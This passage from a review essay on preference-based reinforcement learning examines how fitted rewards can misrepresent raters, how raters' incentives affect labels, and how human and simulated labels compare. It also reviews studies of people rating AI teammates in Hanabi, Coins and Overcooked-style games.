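The dataset contains three main plays, with speed and tidiness of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The majority ranks them in that order and the minority in reverse. Fitting BTL gives a weight of about 0.27 to speed and zero to tidiness. A fourth play is very slightly slower than the (0, 0) play, but its gain in tidiness is twice its loss of speed. The majority prefers the fourth play because the gain in tidiness outweighs the loss of speed, and the minority prefers it because it is slower. The fitted reward ranks it below the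 (0, 0) play. The full proof adds a near-copy of each main play and shows that the fitted reward still reverses the preference when all six plays are in the data.

This failure depends on the reward model having too few features to give each play its own score. A large neural network can score plays more independently, but it still has to generalise from few comparisons per play, so it could fail in a similar way. The example shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it occurs.

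Fitting a separate reward for each rater or group avoids the contradiction but requires more labels per person. Someone still has to decide how to combine the rewards. Ge and colleagues propose a voting rule that never ranks one play below another if every rater prefers the first, and that follows the majority's ranking whenever the reward model can represent it. Choosing such a rule openly seems better than letting the result depend on the mix of raters and sampled pairs.

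### Raters with a stake in the result

Players who label their own games may have a reason to answer dishonestly, because the learned reward determines how the agents will treat them. In the first of the two recordings from the start, both cooks help, and in the second, A helps while B coasts. An honest B picks the second 62% of the time, which under BTL implies a reward difference of 0.5. Cook A's points are 2.5 higher for the first, so the sum of the recovered rewards is 2 higher for the first.

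Now suppose B picks the second recording 95% of the time. Under BTL, this implies a difference of 2.94 instead of 0.5. The combined reward now favours the second recording by 0.44, and the system learns to let B coast. B only had to answer more consistently than an honest BTL rater, without claiming to prefer the worse option, so this kind of exaggeration is difficult to detect.

People change their answers when they know a machine will learn from them. In one study by Treiman and colleagues, cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, people who believed they were training an AI were more willing to reject unfair offers, even at a cost to themselves. They seem to have been trying to teach fairness rather than to gain personally, but their answers still didn't show how they would otherwise have chosen.

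Payments can remove much of the incentive to exaggerate. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) combines BTL learning with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a classic auction method that charges each participant for the harm their reports cause to others. In the kitchen, switching from the first recording to the second takes 2.5 points from A, so B would have to pay 2.5 to gain 0.5.

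The learner estimates A's loss from comparisons, so the charge is never exactly right. Landolt and colleagues prove that the most anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of queries per person, so quadrupling the queries roughly halves it. Their proof assumes payments in money, costs linear in known features, and honest answers that follow BTL with a known noise level. The mechanism therefore addresses dishonesty but not ties, regret or cycles. They tested it in a numerical case study of an electricity market, not with people playing a game.

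Spectators who will never play with the agents are simpler to use because they have nothing to gain from lying. But they can't report what it was like to have B as a partner, so a study that needs the players' own judgement still has to deal with their incentive to lie.

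## Direct comparisons of human and simulated labels

Simulated labels would be a reasonable substitute for human labels if people departed only slightly from the BTL model in practice. Some researchers have checked this by collecting both kinds of label for the same task and comparing the labels, the policies trained on them, or both. All the comparisons below involve a single learning agent, usually a simulated robot that has to walk, run or reach a goal. Most also grade the trained policy by the environment score, which gives simulated labels an advantage because a program computed them from that same score.

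### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues compared human and simulated labels when they introduced their method. On each of eight simulated robot tasks, they trained one agent on 700 human labels and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated ones. Judged by the environment score, 700 human labels were about as effective as 350 to 700 simulated ones, depending on the task. They also trained agents on seven Atari games, using 5,500 human labels for each game. On most of the games, these agents did about as well as agents trained on 5,500 simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 3,300.

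These figures are rough. Each human result comes from a single training run, while each simulated result is an average of three or five runs. One of the researchers, not a contractor, gave the answers for two of the robot tasks.

The difference was large in a few cases, with human labels doing better in some and worse in others. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, human labels worked better than ordinary training with the game's own score as the reward. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores, but the raters helped by rewarding any progress towards overtaking. Human labels also did better than simulated ones for a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions asked raters to prefer a robot that stood upright.

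Those instructions limit what the comparison can show about human judgement. Raters of the one-legged hopper had to put movement to the right first and use height to break near-ties, which is close to a scoring rule. They also had to ignore how the agent got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip, which steers people away from judging by regret. The researchers also removed a penalty on large motor forces from the score because raters couldn't see them. So the experiment shows that people can apply a given rule almost as usefully as a program can, but not that they would have picked the same clips using their own criteria.

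### Fifty votes on every pair

Christiano and colleagues compared policies but not labels. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared both, using about 280,000 answers from 2,033 crowd workers in 46 countries. The crowd taught a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk or run. Training paused for feedback ten times, and each time 50 people compared the clips in each of 200 pairs. The most common answer became the pair's label, and the reward model learned from 100 of the labelled pairs. For a second set of policies, a program labelled the pairs by environment score.

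In the first round the robot had learned nothing about any task, so the same clips could serve for all three. The crowd's label matched the program's on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. In this round the program never labelled a pair a tie, so every tie from the crowd counted as a mismatch. Agreement on the pairs where the crowd picked a winner must have been higher.

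The crowd's labels nevertheless produced better policies at this stage. After 20,000 more training steps, the policy trained on them for standing reached 66% of the return of a policy trained on the environment score, compared with 54% for simulated labels. For walking, the figures were 87% and 69%. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that ties helped. When both clips show a robot flailing, the program still labels one as better, and the reward model is trained as if the difference were real.

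For running, the two kinds of label gave nearly the same result (101% and 96%), although the labels agreed least often on this task. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that labels don't have to agree closely to produce similar policies. They may be right, but this result is weak evidence, because running takes longer to learn than standing or walking. After so few steps, even the policy trained on the score had probably learned little and was easy to match.

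The results changed after the last round of feedback. The table shows average returns before and after that round, again as a fraction of the return from training on the environment score.

| Period | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last feedback | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last feedback | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
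| | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to rank clips that all come close to the target behaviour. Yet agreement among the raters had increased by then. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Agreement was a poor guide to which labels were useful in the first round too. Training on the 100 pairs with the most agreement gave returns of 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, while training on 100 random pairs gave 0.66 and 0.87. The reward model may learn less from pairs that are obvious to rank.

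The crowd may also have wanted something slightly different from what the score measures. Metcalf and colleagues point out that the robot taught to walk by human labels was running, since both its feet left the ground. The crowd may not have been able to tell, or may have liked the faster gait. Nobody asked the crowd to compare the finished policies, so a lower score here doesn't establish that people would have judged the behaviour worse.

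Using only the most common answer also discards information that BTL relies on. If 30 of 50 people prefer a clip and nobody calls a tie, BTL implies a difference in return of about 0.41. If 45 prefer it, the difference is about 2.2, but both pairs get the same label. Fitting the reward to the vote shares would have kept this distinction and allowed a rough test of the BTL formula on real raters.

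### What an agreement rate can show

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward for flying a drone in vertical loops with the judgement of a single rater, the person who had written the reward. The rater labelled 1,000 pairs of clips of the manoeuvre. This took less than five hours, including training. Excluding 76 ties, the rater preferred the clip with the higher reward in 561 of 924 pairs (60.7%), which is 0.21 on the alignment scale from −1 to 1 described at the start.

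Merk and colleagues blame the reward, since inexperience can't explain why someone would disagree with a reward they wrote themselves. They think people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by qualities such as smoothness and timing that are hard to express as a score for each step. The reward also penalises jittery control commands, which a person watching the clips can't see.

But random error could produce the same agreement rate. A rater who valued exactly what the reward measures and followed the BTL model would pick the clip with the higher return 61% of the time if the returns in every pair differed by 0.43. Differences that small are plausible because the clips lasted only 1.25 seconds and the system selected many pairs on which its reward models disagreed.

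The same agreement rate fits a reward that is right, if raters answer noisily, and a reward that is badly wrong, if raters have firm preferences that differ from it. Showing some pairs twice would separate these explanations. The purely noisy rater in this example would give the same answer both times in only 52% of cases (0.61² + 0.39²), while a rater with firm preferences would repeat nearly every answer. Metcalf and colleagues' figures are less ambiguous because they use the most common of 50 answers, which is less sensitive to individual errors.

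Despite the low agreement, the policy trained on human labels flew the loops in simulation and on a real 220-gram drone, as did the policies trained on simulated labels and on the reward itself. The drone also learned from human labels alone to fly a vertical figure-eight, for which nobody had written a reward. However, the rater chose which saved version of the human-trained policy to use, so these successes reflect that choice as well as the learned reward.

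### Simulated raters with human faults

Since human labels are slow to collect, some researchers have tried to make simulated labels more human. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, start with a program that always prefers the clip with the higher environment score and give it one fault at a time. Their general formula for the preference is

P(τ ≻ τ′) = σ(β[Σₜ γᴴ⁻ᵗ rₜ − Σₜ γᴴ⁻ᵗ r′ₜ]),

where H is the length of the clip, β is again the rater's consistency, and γ below 1 gives earlier steps less weight. The benchmark has six raters:

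| Simulated rater | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the higher score |
| Stochastic | Follows the BTL model, with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Picks the wrong clip 10% of the time |
| Myopic | Discounts by γ = 0.9 for each step back from the end |
| Equal | Calls a tie when the scores are close |
| Skip | Declines to answer when both clips score poorly |

The myopic rater weights a step ten steps before the end 35% as much as the last step, and one twenty steps before the end 12% as much. This weighting is a simple version of the human tendency to overweight endings.

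Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE explores before collecting any labels and rescores its old experience whenever the reward changes. PEBBLE did better in most of the environments. Wrong labels, from either BTL noise or the 10% error rate, often hurt both algorithms badly. On the harder walking task, though, raters who called ties or skipped pairs were more useful than the oracle. In the crowd study three years later, people's ties also seemed to help in the first round.

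Lee and colleagues collected no human labels in these tests, so the benchmark measures how well algorithms perform when labels have certain faults, not how common those faults are. A 10% error rate is low compared with the measured mismatches of 25% to 42% in the crowd's first round and 39% for the drone. Later researchers have used more noise. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) alters 16% or 28% of its simulated labels. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, simulate raters whose error rates are mostly between 15% and 40%, because an earlier study found human error rates of 12% to 37%.

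A simulated rater can match a person's error rate and still lead to a different reward. Suppose each of 100 pairs contains a robot that ends up near its goal but on its back, and another that stays upright but further away. The score favours the nearer robot. A rater who makes random errors 39% of the time would still pick it about 61 times, so the reward model would learn the same order as the score, but with too small a gap. A person who dislikes falls might pick the upright robot almost every time, and the model would learn the opposite order. Across a whole dataset, the two raters could still disagree with the score equally often. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) comes closer to this problem by studying errors that depend on features of the behaviour.

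Plenty of current work still treats the score as the ground truth. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that generates extra labels from a few given ones. A generated label counts as correct if it matches a program's label, and more than 90% are correct on most of the listed tasks.

Chhan and colleagues also test a way to combine a crowd's answers that gives more reliable raters more weight. They estimate each rater's reliability from the pattern of agreement between raters, without knowing any right answers. The weights come from the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the labels. With weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, for example, one reliable rater outvotes two unreliable ones who agree with each other. In simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 raters, this weighting usually produced better labels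 than a majority vote when error rates varied widely.

The method assumes that raters make errors independently and that most of them share one idea of good behaviour. Under these assumptions, it can also reveal a minority of raters with a different goal. That would be valuable in a multi-agent game, where raters' preferences depend on their role. But if the two players in a game each give half the labels, neither player's view is in the majority.

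### Does the order of methods survive?

Ranking transfer is possible even if human and simulated labels often disagree. The most useful evidence for assessing it comes from *Preference Transformer*, by Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), who trained three reward models on both kinds of label for 12 datasets of recorded robot behaviour. They then used the same algorithm to train policies on all the learned rewards.

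The standard model is the usual BTL setup, which bases each step's reward only on the current state and action, then adds up the rewards. The history model lets the reward depend on everything that has happened in the clip so far. The researchers' own transformer model also learns how much weight to give each moment. The researchers provided the human labels themselves, between 100 and 1,000 per dataset, by comparing three-second clips. The table shows average results by task type, with four datasets each. Maze and locomotion scores are normalised so that 100 is expert level, while the robot-arm figures are success rates in percent.

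| Tasks | Labels | Standard | History | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Simulated | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| | Human | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Locomotion | Simulated | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| | Human | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Simulated | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| | Human | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The three models rank in the same order with human and simulated labels for mazes and the robot arm. For locomotion, the history model ranks first with simulated labels, but the transformer ranks first with human labels.

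The results on individual datasets are less reassuring. Comparing three models in pairs on 12 datasets gives 36 comparisons, one of which is a tie under simulated labels. In 24 of the other 35, the same model wins under both human and simulated labels, where guessing would give 17 or 18. All 11 maze comparisons agree, but only 13 of the other 24 do, which is about what we would expect by chance. Many of those differences between models are small compared with the variation between runs, so some of the reversals must be due to chance.

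On a dataset of mixed-quality hopping, switching from simulated to human labels completely reversed the ranking of the three models. The standard, history and transformer models scored 80, 86 and 39 with simulated labels, and 58, 39 and 69 with human labels. Standard deviations over eight runs were high, at 24 to 38 points, but the gaps between the best and worst models were also large, which makes this reversal harder to dismiss.

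Two methods can also rank the same under simulated and human labels while the gap between them changes. In locomotion, the transformer model beat the standard one by half a point with simulated labels, which alone would have given a researcher almost no reason to use it, and by 21 points with human labels.

Switching from simulated to human labels lowered the standard model's average in all three groups of tasks, while the transformer's stayed about level or improved in two of them. Kim, Park and colleagues attribute this to context. In one of their examples, the program that simulates labels prefers a robot that is closer to the goal even though it has flipped over, and the person prefers the other robot. They describe disagreement between human and simulated labels as "quite high" on all tasks. The standard model's drop matters for multi-agent games because most of the methods tested there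 also assume that rewards for single steps add up.

These results should be treated with caution because the labellers had also designed the transformer model and were following their own instructions to mark down falls. The researchers again graded the policies by environment score, but for the mazes they also watched anonymised pairs of plays and preferred the transformer-trained agents to both alternatives. In that one setting, the transformer model came first with simulated labels, with human labels and in human judgement of the results.

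Other researchers later reused some of these human labels to test a method that trains a policy directly on preferences, without a reward model. The method ranked first on average with both human and simulated labels. But when they combined the transformer reward with a different policy algorithm, it performed much worse with simulated labels than with human ones. They warned against treating the two kinds of label as interchangeable. They also left out the maze tasks because of a serious bug in the environment's code. This matters because the mazes provide the clearest evidence for ranking transfer.

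Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, also used both simulated and human teachers. Before any labelling, their method trains the reward model to give poor behaviour the lowest reward. It matched or beat existing methods with both kinds of teacher. This is encouraging, but papers tend to introduce methods that do well in every reported test, so a new method's success under both kinds of label is weaker evidence than a consistent ranking of older methods across both would be.

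*AlpacaFarm* (2023) tested ranking transfer more directly, for language models. It ranked several training methods under preferences simulated by language models and under human preferences, and the two rankings agreed closely. This supports developing methods in simulation, but it is weaker evidence for games, because the simulated rater in *AlpacaFarm* reads the same text as a person would, whereas a program that reads a game's score gets quite different information from a person watching the screen.

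### From one agent to several

Some of these findings probably carry over to games with several players. People will see ties where the scores differ slightly, which should be common in recordings of expert teams. Raters' trouble with nearly finished behaviour could also arise in offline multi-agent learning, where datasets often contain a large share of expert play and nobody can ask for easier comparisons later.

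The instructions given to raters will matter at least as much for teams as they did for the robots. "Prefer the robot that moves further right" has no obvious equivalent for a team. If a designer tells raters to prefer the team that serves more dishes, their labels will be close to the score, but mostly because the instructions repeat the score.

We shouldn't expect the agreement rates themselves to carry over to multi-agent games. A person judging a walking robot watches one body, which is responsible for whatever happens. In a game, the rater has to follow several players and decide who deserves the credit. Suppose one cook chops and the other serves, and both jobs are needed for a dish worth 10 points. Raters might give all the credit to the cook who serves, because serving visibly completes the dish. Their judgements of whole teams could still match the score perfectly, but if they labelled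 each player separately, the learned rewards would give the first cook no reason to chop.

Separate labels for each player also create more chances for disagreement. If the crowd's best rate, 75%, held independently for each player, all the labels for a pair of plays would match the score 56% of the time with two players and 32% of the time with four. Nika and colleagues' guarantee has a corruption limit of half the samples. If every mismatch counted as corruption, two players would fall just inside that limit, at 44%, and four would fall well outside it, at 68%. This count is pessimistic because some mismatches would reflect legitimate human preferences or ordinary BTL noise.

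Raters also have beliefs about what the agents can do, and a human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that these beliefs significantly affect preferences. With several players, raters' beliefs about how the players respond to one another matter too, as in the kitchen example.

A ranking of methods based on simulated labels is even less certain to hold under human labels in games, because multi-agent methods differ in ways that single-agent comparisons never test. For instance, MAGPIE beat methods that learn from one label for the whole team, but its per-agent labels came from exact formulas. Human raters might find it hard to judge one agent in a crowded scene but easy to say which team did better. MAGPIE's advantage could then shrink or reverse, and the experiments with walking robots or drones don't indicate whether it would.

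## Ratings by people who played with AI agents

In several studies, people played games with AI agents and then rated them as partners. These studies help show whether the environment score ranks agents as people do. If it doesn't, simulated labels made from the score will favour the wrong agents.

### Eight partners in a card game

In the card game Hanabi, players work together to stack coloured cards in order. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own, and they can communicate only through a limited number of hints, such as pointing out all of the other player's red cards. The team scores between 0 and 25.

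Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people each play eight two-player games, four with each of two AI partners. Participants didn't know which agents they had, and the first game with each was practice. They earned $5 plus a dollar for every point of their average score in the other six games.

After each block of four games, participants answered questions about their bot partner on seven-point scales. Six of the answers were summed into a teamwork rating from 0 to 35. These covered the quality of the teamwork, whether each side understood the other's intentions, whether the person trusted the bot, whether the bot was predictable, and whether the team would do well in a future game.

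One of the eight agents made random legal moves, two followed handwritten rules, and five were trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers also measured each agent's score with a copy of itself and with unrelated AI agents. The table shows how each kind of score correlated with the teamwork rating.

| Score | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| With the human participant | 0.35 | 0.20 |
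| With a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| With unrelated AI agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |

A correlation of 0.20 means that the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Without the random agent, the fitted line rises by only about 2 rating points for every 10 extra points in the game.

Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's average score with other AI predicts its rating better than its average score with people, but the evidence is thin. An agent's score with a copy of itself was the better predictor only when the random agent was included. Without the random agent, the only AI-only score that beat the human-AI score was the one from pairing separately trained versions of the same agent, which had a correlation of 0.23 with ratings. That score exists only for the five trained agents, so the two correlations cover different sets of partners.

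The result for unrelated AI partners matters more for simulated labels, since the benchmarks described earlier use recordings of AI teams. The two agents that scored highest with unrelated partners, trained by methods called Other-Play and Any-Play, averaged 16.4 and 16.1 points, but people gave them low ratings. Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, which discourages reliance on private conventions. These agents averaged only 12.5 to 14.8 points with unrelated partners, but the best of them came first when playing with copies of itself, scoring 24.2 points to Other-Play's 23.9. Which agent ranks highest under the labels therefore depends on the agents' partners in the recordings.

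Seven agents are very few for this kind of analysis. The published significance levels seem to treat all 482 ratings as independent, but an agent's score with other AI is a single number shared by everyone who rated that agent. If we compared average scores with average ratings for seven agents, even a correlation of 0.7 wouldn't be significant at the usual 5% level. The figure of 0.05 is best read as no visible relationship among these seven agents, and it doesn't show that none exists.

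### Moves that look plainly bad

Siu and colleagues also counted dominated moves, which leave a player worse off than some alternative whatever the partner does. The two kinds they counted were discarding a card the player knows is playable and playing a card the player knows is unplayable.

With the random agent excluded, discarding playable cards had a correlation of −0.20 with the rating. In the fitted line, each percentage point of such discards lowers the rating by 9 points, about a quarter of the scale. But the seven agents made this mistake in at most 0.5% of their moves, so the data cover only half a percentage point. The two rule-based agents also made it most often, and people may have disliked something else about them.

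To record reactions as they happened, the researchers added a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable" and deliberately gave no examples of what should count. When people clicked after the AI discarded a card, the card was known to be playable 13% of the time. When they clicked after the AI played a card, the card was known to be unplayable 43% of the time. Each kind of mistake made up about 1% of moves or less in games between AI agents, so people were probably reacting to these mistakes. But most clicks followed other moves, and the figures don't show how often people didn't click after one of these mistakes.

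Dominated moves could explain how a partner gets a good score but a poor rating. Suppose an agent discards a playable card when another copy is still in the deck. The team can still finish with 25 points, in which case the final score doesn't reflect the mistake. But the human saw the agent pass up an easy point and might trust it less from then on.

People can also mistake a good move for a bad one. Siu and colleagues cite AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which observers thought was a mistake until they understood that it was decisive. They suggest training such moves out of AI partners or explaining them to people beforehand. A reward fitted to human labels might penalise these moves without anyone intending it. That would be a fault if the aim was to win, but perhaps not if the aim was to build a partner people are comfortable with.

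Playing unplayable cards doesn't fully explain why Other-Play and Any-Play got low ratings, though Siu and colleagues suggest it was part of the reason. In their table, these agents made this mistake in 1.2% of moves, compared with 0.8% to 1.0% for the highly rated Off-Belief agents. Without the random agent, the correlation between the mistake and the rating was only 0.06 and not significant.

The measure with the highest correlation was instantaneous coordination, roughly how closely one player's move is tied to the other's next move. Its correlation was 0.33 when the random agent was excluded. It was also the only measure fitted with a curve instead of a straight line, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Siu and colleagues tested 11 measures on these few agents, so some of the differences between correlations are probably due to chance.

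### Partners who take your coins

Hanabi players share one score, but in the game Coins each player has their own, so a skilful partner can be bad for the person playing with it. Two players move around a small room and pick up coins in two colours, with one colour assigned to each player. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

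McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, trained selfish and prosocial agents for this game. Each came in a steady version and a "trembling" version, in which a separate program overrode half of the agent's actions. In the first of three studies, 101 people played 12 one-minute games and earned 10 cents a point. After each game they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent their partner seemed. After every second game they said which of the last two partners they preferred, so each participant compared every pair of agents.

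Participants tended to prefer partners with whom they scored higher. The researchers fitted a logistic regression of preference on the difference in score between two games, which is close to using the BTL formula with the score as the return. Each extra point multiplied the odds of preferring a partner by 1.12. A 10-point advantage therefore gives odds of about 3 to 1, or 76%, although participants answered on a five-point scale rather than making yes-or-no choices.

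Ratings of warmth and competence predicted preferences better than the score did, accounting for 44% of the variation compared with 36%. People preferred partners they saw as warm and, after allowing for warmth, partners who seemed less competent. Similarly, they preferred the trembling selfish agent to the steady one, probably because a clumsy opponent takes fewer of the player's coins, though McKee and colleagues leave the reason open.

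This last preference would be hard to detect from a team score. When a selfish agent takes a coin of its own colour, the team gains 1 point. When it takes one of the partner's coins, the agent gains 1 and the partner loses 2, so the team loses 1. An agent that takes both colours equally often therefore adds about zero to the team's total, whether it's fast or slow. But the partner loses more coins to a fast agent, and so has good reason to care about its speed. The team score better matches people's broader preference for prosocial agents over selfish ones, since prosocial agents earned much more as a team in training.

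The warmth ratings' advantage over the score is partly built into the comparison, because people who call an agent warm and then say they prefer it may be reporting one overall impression twice. The warmth ratings still improved predictions when the regression also included the score, but they don't give a program anything to compute from a recording of play.

In a second study, with 99 people, McKee and colleagues added 2 points to every outcome so that no one could lose points. Warmth and competence then accounted for 50% of the variation. The score still predicted preferences, but much less well than before, and apparent competence again counted against a partner.

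The third study used a choice with consequences instead of a stated preference. Each of 301 people played one game with one agent, rated the agent, and then decided whether to play the next game with it or alone. Ratings of warmth and competence predicted this decision best, with an R² of 0.24, compared with 0.10 for the score from the first game. Each additional point of warmth on the five-point scale roughly doubled the odds of staying with the agent, while competence made no detectable difference. Because the alternative was to play alone, these decisions show which agents people would accept as partners, but don't directly show which of two agents they would choose.

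Which of the four agents someone had played with predicted the decision better (R² = 0.19) than their score did. The score from one minute of play is a noisy measure of what a partner is like, because it also depends on where the coins appear and how well the person plays. An agent's average score over many games might have predicted people's decisions better than a single score.

People's feelings about a partner can also affect the score. Participants wrote that they felt angry at the selfish agents and guilty about exploiting the prosocial ones. One participant tried not to take many points from a partner who seemed too nice. Such restraint lowers a person's score with a partner they like, which would weaken the link between score and preference.

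### Cooking games in which the best scorer wins

Studies using versions of Overcooked are more encouraging. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) compared two agents for the original game. Both trained with copies of themselves, but one had randomly varying rewards for particular jobs, such as putting onions in the pot, which exposed it to many styles of play. Twice in each of five kitchens, 59 people played with each agent for 45 seconds and then picked the partner they preferred.

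In four kitchens, teams with the second agent delivered significantly more dishes, and most people preferred that agent. In the fifth, Forced Coordination, the second agent had no advantage in score or preference. This kitchen separates the two cooks, so each depends on the other for part of the work, and the varied rewards applied only to jobs on one side. The score and people's choices agreed in all five kitchens, although each kitchen tested only one pair of agents.

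The most recent study, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, October 2026), compared three agents in a restaurant game called Burrito. Each player could see only a small area around their own character, so partners were often out of sight. The study's own agent, PIP, estimates where an unseen partner is and what they are likely to do next. The other two, GAMMA and GOAT, came from earlier work. All three had trained with partners produced by a generative model. Sixty-six people played one two-minute game with each agent, in random order and without knowing which was which, and then ranked the three.

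| Agent | Average score with people | Ranked first | Overall rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | 476.0 | 72.7% | 5.27 |
| GOAT | 370.4 | 12.1% | 3.18 |
| GAMMA | 355.7 | 15.2% | 3.45 |

The top scorer, PIP, was also the clear favourite and had the highest ratings in all six survey categories, including predictability and adaptability. It had also scored highest on average with 12 unfamiliar AI partners in each of four kitchens. In Hanabi, by contrast, scores with unrelated AI partners had predicted people's ratings poorly.

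Of the other two agents, GOAT scored slightly higher, but GAMMA got more first places (ten to eight) and higher ratings in all six categories. These differences are small, and the gap in average score was less than the standard error of either average. The study is good evidence that people notice a large difference in performance, but it provides almost no evidence about whether score and preference agree when two partners perform about equally well.

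*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduced TALENTS, an agent that estimates its partner's strategy and updates the estimate during the game. In a study, 119 participants each played a four-minute game with each of TALENTS, GAMMA and a simpler baseline, for a bonus of up to $3. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either other agent. Participants also rated TALENTS higher than the simpler baseline for trust and for how fluently the team worked together, but the paper reports no such advantage over GAMMA.

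This could mean that the difference between TALENTS and GAMMA affected people's opinions of the agents less than it affected the score. It could also be due to a lack of data. Judging from the published test statistics, scores from about 86 people remained after quality checks, but ratings from only about 64 did, so a real difference in ratings would have been harder to detect.

### What a dish is worth

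McDonald and Gonzalez's first experiment can't separate liking a partner from liking the higher score that comes with it. Their second experiment, with 116 people, helps separate the two. Participants played with three versions of the agent trained with varying rewards. They could set the first version to encourage, discourage or stay neutral about two jobs, delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot. The second and third versions had fixed settings, which participants could see only for the second. Participants earned a bonus for each dish delivered.

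After every round, participants rated their partner on 21-step scales. When control was equal, each additional dish was associated with ratings about 1.2 steps higher for both effectiveness and enjoyment. When scores were equal, participants rated the controllable partner about 1.6 steps higher for effectiveness and 1.4 steps higher for enjoyment than the partner with hidden settings. Control was therefore associated with a slightly larger increase in ratings than one extra dish. Participants also gave higher ratings when they thought a partner had followed its settings, especially if they had chosen those settings themselves.

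Simulated labels based on dishes would not capture any of this extra value. For example, an agent might leave the onions to the human, as asked, in one recorded round and keep putting them in the pot in another, with eight dishes in each. A program that counts dishes would score the rounds equally, and even a spectator would have to know about the request to tell them apart.

At the end, participants chose a partner for one more round, and most of the choices predicted by McDonald and Gonzalez's model were for the controllable one. Participants who chose it could set it up again. In three kitchens, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings did at least as well on average. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people gave up some performance for a more predictable partner. But there were nine possible settings, and participants had played only three rounds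 with the controllable partner in the kitchen where they chose its settings, so many may not have known which settings scored best.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from how much the partners differed in skill. A wider range of skill increases a correlation even if people's attitudes stay the same. With the same slope and noise, doubling the spread of scores would raise a correlation of 0.20 to about 0.38. In Hanabi, all three correlations fell sharply without the random agent. In the Burrito study, PIP scored 28% more than the next agent, a large difference that participants could notice.

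The Burrito game displayed the score throughout each round, so people may also have used it to decide which partner was best. A participant unsure how to rank three partners could have ranked them by remembered score, which would look like agreement between score and judgement. Hiding the score might reduce the agreement, but visibility can't explain the whole difference between the games, because Hanabi players also see their progress in the stacks of played cards on the table.

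Pay doesn't explain it either, because the Hanabi and Coins studies also paid for points, and their participants still cared about other things. Bonuses for points should bring ratings and scores closer together, since they give people a reason to prefer partners who help them score. Someone with no money at stake, such as a spectator, might therefore give the score even less weight.

The relation between ratings and scores probably also depends on the game. In a kitchen game, a partner who blocks the way irritates the other cook and delays the next dish, which lowers both the rating and the score. In Hanabi, an odd discard may irritate a partner without lowering the score. In Coins, a partner can annoy someone by playing well for itself.

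Some of the contrast may come from the statistics, because the Hanabi correlation combines ratings from different people, while the Burrito study asked each person to rank the same three agents. In this invented example, two players each play with partners X and Y.

| | Score with X | Score with Y | Rating of X | Rating of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 20 | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| Player 2 | 12 | 8 | 26 | 22 |

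Both players score higher with X and rate X higher, so the score predicts both preferences. Yet the correlation between score and rating across the four games is −0.6, because player 1 plays better and rates more harshly. Each BTL label comes from one person's comparison, so differences in harshness between people don't affect it. The Hanabi correlation may therefore underestimate how well the score would predict such comparisons.

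Scores can also rank agents perfectly while correlating weakly with individual ratings. Suppose agents' true average ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points and follow their average scores exactly, while individual ratings of the same agent have a standard deviation of 7. The correlation between agents' average scores and individual ratings would be 0.39. If each agent's ratings were averaged over 60 people, about as many ratings per agent as in the Hanabi study, the correlation would rise to about 0.96.

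These calculations weaken the case that score and preference conflict, but don't eliminate it. Averaging can't explain why the agents that did best with unrelated AI got low ratings from people, or why people in Coins preferred a clumsy selfish partner to a steady one. The evidence so far suggests that score identifies a much better partner fairly reliably in cooking games, but may be unreliable when partners are similar in skill or when people care about how their partners play.

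### Rating partners is not comparing plays

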